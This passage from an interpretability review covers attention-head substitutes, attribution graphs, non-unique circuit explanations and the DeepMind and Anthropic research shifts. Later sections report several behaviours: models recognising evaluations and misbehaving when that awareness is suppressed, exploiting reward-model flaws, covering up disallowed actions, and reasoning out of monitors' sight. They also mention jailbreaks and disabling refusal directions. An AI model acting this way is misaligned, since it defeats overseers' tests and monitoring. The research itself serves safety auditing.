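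No unit does well in every column. Few of the methods are both exact and able to combine several heads.

### Copying in many pieces

A head that copies whatever it attends to must carry many directions, but Lorsa heads, autoencoder features and multi-token transcoder features each write only one. These methods therefore split copying and succession into many units, the same problem that Luger and colleagues raised about autoencoders. The Lorsa heads listed for Pythia-160M, for example, include separate induction heads for "you", "ve", last names, abbreviations, and words after "and" or "with".

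One reply is to regroup Lorsa heads that share queries and keys and describe each group as a whole, since these heads often do related things. But He and colleagues admit that such a group is almost the same as an ordinary head, apart from the limit on how many of its directions are active. Some groups also have no clear theme, which brings back the problem of polysemantic heads.

Jermyn and colleagues grouped multi-token transcoder features by the heads they use. Induction features ended up together, but group sizes varied smoothly over a wide range. If attention jobs came in natural sizes, there should have been many small groups for simple associations and a few large ones for copying. Without that separation, the analyst has to decide where one job ends.

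Another reply is to let each unit have as many directions as it needs, but make extra directions costly. Jermyn and colleagues had started with this approach, training a wide attention layer to imitate the original one. For each head, they considered a penalty of the form

$$\left(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \,\lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1,$$

where $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. In theory, this would separate unrelated associations into different heads and keep induction in one. In practice, some of the new heads were readable, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers blame the training setup more than the idea, and they moved on to simpler experiments.

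### Where heads attend

The output side of a head has proved much easier to simplify than the attention pattern. Lorsa reduces each head's values to one dimension, but its queries and keys have as many dimensions as the original head's. When He and colleagues reduced that number, performance dropped sharply. They suggest that some attention functions, such as induction, may need many dimensions.

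Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. They couldn't find a setup that matched the real patterns well with a reasonably small number of active pairs. About a thousand induction pairs accounted for nearly all of the match they did get, and adding more barely improved it. Many of these pairs were easy to interpret, including one for surnames and one for syllables in words that start with C or K.

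QK attribution avoids this difficulty by explaining one attention score at a time. It can use as many feature pairs as the example requires, but it produces a new list for each example and no general rule for the head. The complete replacement models for Qwen3-1.7B have the same limitation because their lists of feature pairs also describe particular connections. The bracket-counting circuit does follow a general rule, but it comes from a model whose training made such rules more likely.

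### Whether a substitute computes the same thing

Training Lorsa to match a layer's output doesn't force it to reach that output in the same way. He and colleagues tested a version of Lorsa that had to keep the original queries and keys. It left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.2% when training could change them. The researchers take the difference as a sign that Lorsa learns something the original queries and keys don't contain, but it could equally mean that Lorsa fits the output better by attending differently from the model. The experiments on artificial sequences had already shown that heads with different attention patterns can have the same combined effect.

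Substitutes for MLP layers raise the same concern. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes full replacement models, which run on the substitute's outputs alone, from local replacement models, which also correct the substitute's errors on the current prompt. This correction guarantees that a local replacement model reproduces the original output, so the match can't count as evidence for the explanation.

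The corrections can also be too large to ignore. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes circuits in which removing the error terms severely disrupts the model. Error terms also limit QK attribution. Kamath and colleagues showed that a "correct answer" feature directs attention in multiple-choice questions, but error terms obscured most of what produces that feature.

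The best reply is to intervene on the original model. Kamath and colleagues did this for the banana question by changing the features in the real heads' queries, which changed the answer. The evidence from He and colleagues is weaker because they mainly traced effects through their own substitute heads. Luger and colleagues expect that a unit shaped roughly like an attention head is more likely to be faithful than an arbitrary one, but they have not shown this.

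They also suggest trying the existing methods on a few early heads that people already understand. The line-width head would be a fair test. The answer-selection head would be harder. If it is a single unit with many dimensions, as they suspect, a method that allows only one output direction per unit would have to split it into several units.

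## From labelled parts to an explanation of a whole model

Even if one of these units worked perfectly and researchers could describe every part of a model accurately, they would still have to explain how the parts combine to produce an answer. Nobody has done this for any language model that people use. The most ambitious attempts explain one answer at a time, and even these explanations leave out a lot.

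### What "black box" means when the weights are public

Anyone can download GPT-2 small, read each of its roughly 124 million weights, and calculate exactly what it will output for a given text. People still call such models black boxes. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, separates two meanings of that phrase. One is that we can't look inside, which is true for anyone who can use a model only through a company's online service. The other is that we don't yet fully understand what we see inside. Henry compares this second problem with the study of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s, and they still argue about what it does and why.

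GPT-2 small is a black box only in the sense that nobody fully understands it yet. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn, so there is no design document to consult. The weights determine every output, but getting a prediction from them requires running the model, and each run covers only one prompt. Researchers still lack a description, much shorter than the weights, that would predict what the model does on untried text. A role label is an attempt at one small piece of that description.

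### What would count as a full explanation

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared explaining a whole model to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, similarly describes the long-term aim of Anthropic's team as splitting a model into interpretable components and describing how they interact to support its behaviour. Such an explanation should let people do things they can't do with the raw weights. Bushnaq and colleagues name two: editing a model's weights with predictable results, and predicting how it will behave on kinds of text the study didn't cover.

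Researchers can also measure how much an explanation leaves out by substituting it for the part of the model it describes. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated this for sparse autoencoders. Inserting one of the best then available at a single layer usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The last reductions in loss take the most compute, so a rise that looks small can undo a lot of training. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

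Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse Python models, largely agreed with this measure and proposed also checking whether people can give necessary and sufficient conditions for each feature to be active. Both checks are needed because a copy of the model would lose no performance but explain nothing. A list of role labels could be easy to read and still make a useless program, as happened with some of Hayes and colleagues' programs for attention heads.

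### Counting the connections

A complete list of head roles would leave out most of what such a program needs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and any head can affect any head in a later layer. There are 66 ways to choose an earlier and a later layer, so the number of pairs of heads is

$$\binom{12}{2} \times 12 \times 12 = 66 \times 144 = 9{,}504.$$

Each pair can interact through the later head's queries, keys or values, so there are 28,512 possible connections. Most of them probably do little on any given prompt, but we can't tell from the labels which ones matter. For example, we can't tell from the name "previous-token head" that induction heads depend on this type of head.

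The number of possible routes grows much faster for longer chains. If information passes through at most one head in each layer, it has 13 options per layer (one of the 12 heads, or none). That gives $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, routes through the model's 12 layers. Kamath and colleagues ran into this problem when trying to work out which heads connect two distant features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They avoided it by tracing only between features in adjacent layers.

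A complete catalogue of heads would also leave out the MLPs, which hold two-thirds of the weights in GPT-2 small's layers. Each layer has four 768-by-768 attention matrices, with about 2.4 million weights in total, and two 768-by-3,072 MLP matrices, with about 4.7 million.

### Tracing single answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace whole computations in a commercial model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to substitute for the model's MLP layers. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the output, and drew the result as an attribution graph with features as nodes and influences as edges. Then they removed the minor nodes and grouped related features by hand.

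One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route. To check the Texas step, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The answer changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the Texas step because they made the changes in the original model and used the transcoder only to choose what to change.

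A list of head roles would cover only a small part of this computation. In many of the graphs, attention in the lower layers moves information from earlier tokens, and much of the remaining computation happens at the final position. A head might move "Texas" to that position, but its label wouldn't explain how the model gets from Texas to Austin.

The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and they write that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. When they studied how the model writes rhyming couplets, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems. In the others, they couldn't tell whether the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

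Some of the gaps come from the method. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the model's activations exactly, so each graph needs error nodes to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret an error node, and a path that leads back to one stops there. The graphs also take the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed, so they can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why a head at the second token attended to the first.

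For some prompts, the main thing to explain is why the model attended to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph had a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but this explains only that the model repeated the name because it attended to it, not why it attended to it. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this gap made the graphs useless for many prompts, which is why they added QK attribution.

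Labels for features can mislead, just as labels for heads can. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds to text about law and government in Texas, although the question has nothing to do with law. On another prompt, the legal part of its meaning could matter. Lindsey and colleagues also found features in late layers that activate just before an expected word and lower its probability, including one for "Austin". They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, as copy suppression in head 10.7 may do, but are unsure of their exact role.

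### Progress in 2026

Results from 2026 have filled some of these gaps, mostly in small models. OpenMOSS's replacement model for Qwen3-1.7B covers attention as well as MLP layers, and parameter decomposition handles both with one method. Bushnaq and colleagues used their decomposition to rewrite by hand the part of a very small language model involved in predicting emotions, and the edit had a predictable effect. This is a harder test than finding a plausible label, because an edit based on a wrong explanation should fail, but they call it a proof of concept.

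The most optimistic recent claim is about neurons in MLP layers. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He examined "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By his preliminary estimate, roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

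If this holds up, MLP layers will be much easier to label than most people expected. The percentages depend on how weak an activation must be for the analyst to ignore it and on what counts as one job, which is also why counts of polysemantic heads vary so much. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against taking any single score too precisely. testingthewaters (*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026) praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to models with unpublished designs. A label for every neuron would still not explain how the neurons work together, although Cammarata's programme includes studying their circuits.

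Another approach skips the circuits and translates a model's internal state into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but didn't mention this in its output. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. The descriptions can show what information is present, but not which heads or neurons put it there.

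### Several explanations that pass the same tests

A complete explanation of a model might also not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests can single out one explanation of a given behaviour. They call this the identifiability of explanations, after the term in statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR (whether two inputs differ). The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

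An explanation has to specify an algorithm and where in the network it runs. Several algorithms can compute the same function, such as XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if only the first condition holds. Another checks whether only input A is 1 and whether only input B is 1, then outputs 1 if either condition holds. They always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps are different.

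Researchers usually either find a circuit first and then interpret it, or choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried both:

- They started with circuits by deleting parts of the network in every possible combination and keeping the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. There were 85. They then listed every consistent way of reading a circuit's neurons as logic gates, which gave an average of about 536 readings per circuit.
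- When they started with algorithms, they tested just two candidates. They looked for groups of neurons that matched an algorithm's intermediate steps, so that changing the neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the step. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The same neuron can have two readings. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. If we count anything above 0.25 as "on", the neuron detects that at least one input is 1. If we set the threshold at 0.75, it detects that both are. Later neurons may rule out one of these readings, but in the trained network hundreds of combinations of readings remained possible.

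As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. The circuit search did not give exactly one interpretation for any network. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

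One objection is that XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), while a language model handles an enormous variety of text, and these more varied demands might eliminate most of the alternative explanations. One of the experiments supports this. When the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although adding more than four gates made little further difference. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may be different but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. Makou and colleagues had found a milder version of the problem in real language models, where different circuits performed the same function.

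Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments either, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node. A stricter test might help more, because running a circuit by itself ignores whatever the experimenter deleted. If a network computes XOR twice and combines the results, each half passes as the whole explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify anything it leaves out. Parameter decomposition partly meets this requirement because its pieces must add up to the network's weights, but that doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

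One can also argue that an explanation need not be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which use different quantities and make the same predictions. In the dispute over misleading activation patches, defenders of the criticised method replied in part that its explanations still helped people predict and control the model. That standard is reasonable for someone who needs only those predictions, but less reassuring if the explanation has to hold on new inputs or after further training, where explanations that passed the same tests could disagree.

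### Why two leading teams changed their aims

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now starts from a safety problem and chooses a measurable task to stand in for it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own, and that models had become more interesting to study because they now showed behaviours such as recognising tests and exploiting flaws in their tasks.

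They give several reasons for thinking that near-complete reverse-engineering is still "far out of reach":

- Features overlap, both within layers and across them.
- Sparse autoencoders leave a large error that shows no sign of going away.
- Self-repair prevents experimenters from getting clean results when they intervene on a part.
- Models now write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of what needs explaining.
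- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the best ordinary ones.

Their own work on sparse autoencoders in 2024 also influenced the decision. They had measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, and later found it hard to say what an improvement on that measure meant. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

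Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without needing to know which heads detect a test, and it worked at least as well as anything from the autoencoders.

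A year later, Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but now gives more weight to work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He mentions that models have carried out cyber exploits against real systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that someone has to find out why. Reading what a model writes is also becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

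Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is turning out to be feasible. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these translations, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

### The case for continuing

Neither team claims that the ambitious goal is impossible. Nanda and colleagues call it one bet among several and don't want everyone to stop pursuing it. They disagree with its supporters mostly about where one more researcher would do the most good and how soon the work has to produce results. They particularly value results within two to five years, in case very powerful AI arrives by then. Someone who expects it to arrive later has less reason to give up on a slow project.

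Critics of the change also doubt that researchers can plan important discoveries by working backwards from an application. Newton could hardly have justified mechanics by listing its uses. The pragmatic reply is that curiosity is a fine starting point, but researchers can easily fool themselves without a test at the end. A researcher could accept both points and continue with ambitious work, as long as the explanations make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

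The practical argument for ambitious work is that some uses require more than a rough idea of what is going on inside a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that people can find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) only by trial and error. If people could see inside models well enough, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge a model has, but a direction found with one pair of prompts isn't enough for that.

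Bushnaq and colleagues think that methods based on activations will have trouble explaining a whole model. A transcoder imitates a layer using functions of a different form, so its features are hard to relate back to the weights that do the computing. Their own method splits the weights themselves into pieces. If researchers could, without changing the model's output, remove every piece wherever the method treats it as unimportant, they could combine explanations of single prompts into an explanation of the model, which attribution graphs don't allow. The current decomposition doesn't fully meet that condition.

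Leo Gao and his colleagues have pursued the same goal by training sparse models. Nanda and colleagues want to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks rather than by its approximation error. By that standard, Gao's team got a good result when they correctly predicted that their model would misread long nested lists. The hand-edited emotion circuit is also a good result, but both results come from very small models.

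### What a partial explanation can support

Partial explanations are much better at showing that a mechanism exists than at showing that it doesn't. One prompt and a well-designed intervention were enough to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use Texas as an intermediate step in reaching the answer Austin. Showing that a model never deceives its users would require ruling out every mechanism for deception on every input, including mechanisms that run through parts nobody has explained.

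Finding one cause doesn't rule out others. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the systems that score its answers, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the flaws did contribute, and suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". But an auditor who stopped there would have missed a larger cause. The graph showed that these features contributed only weakly, and that most of the support for "Chocolate" came through general cooking features.

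How much a clean audit should reassure anyone depends on how often the method would have found a problem. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and our method would detect such a goal 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.70}{0.10 \times 0.70 + 0.90} \approx 0.072.$$

The audit lowers the risk only from 10% to about 7%. With a detection rate of 95%, the same result would lower it to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise conclude that if their own method found no problem, this would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

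Nobody knows how often researchers would detect a goal that arises by accident. They can estimate the rate for goals they plant, by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking a team that doesn't know the goal to find it. These exercises help researchers compare detection methods, but a planted goal may be easier to find than one that forms during ordinary training.

Role labels are especially weak evidence that a behaviour is absent. A head that does nothing on the audited texts may become active on others, or when another head fails. Even if every head in a model had a harmless label, a harmful behaviour could arise from the MLP layers, or from several correctly labelled heads acting together.

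Partial knowledge of a model can be enough to refute a claim that it is safe. Without explaining the whole model, Anthropic's researchers showed that Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was misleading. The true rate could be higher than the 8% they found, because subtracting the direction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. Similarly, researchers who found that a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests could predict that removing it would disable the refusals. They would have needed to know far more about the model to guarantee that nothing else could disable them.
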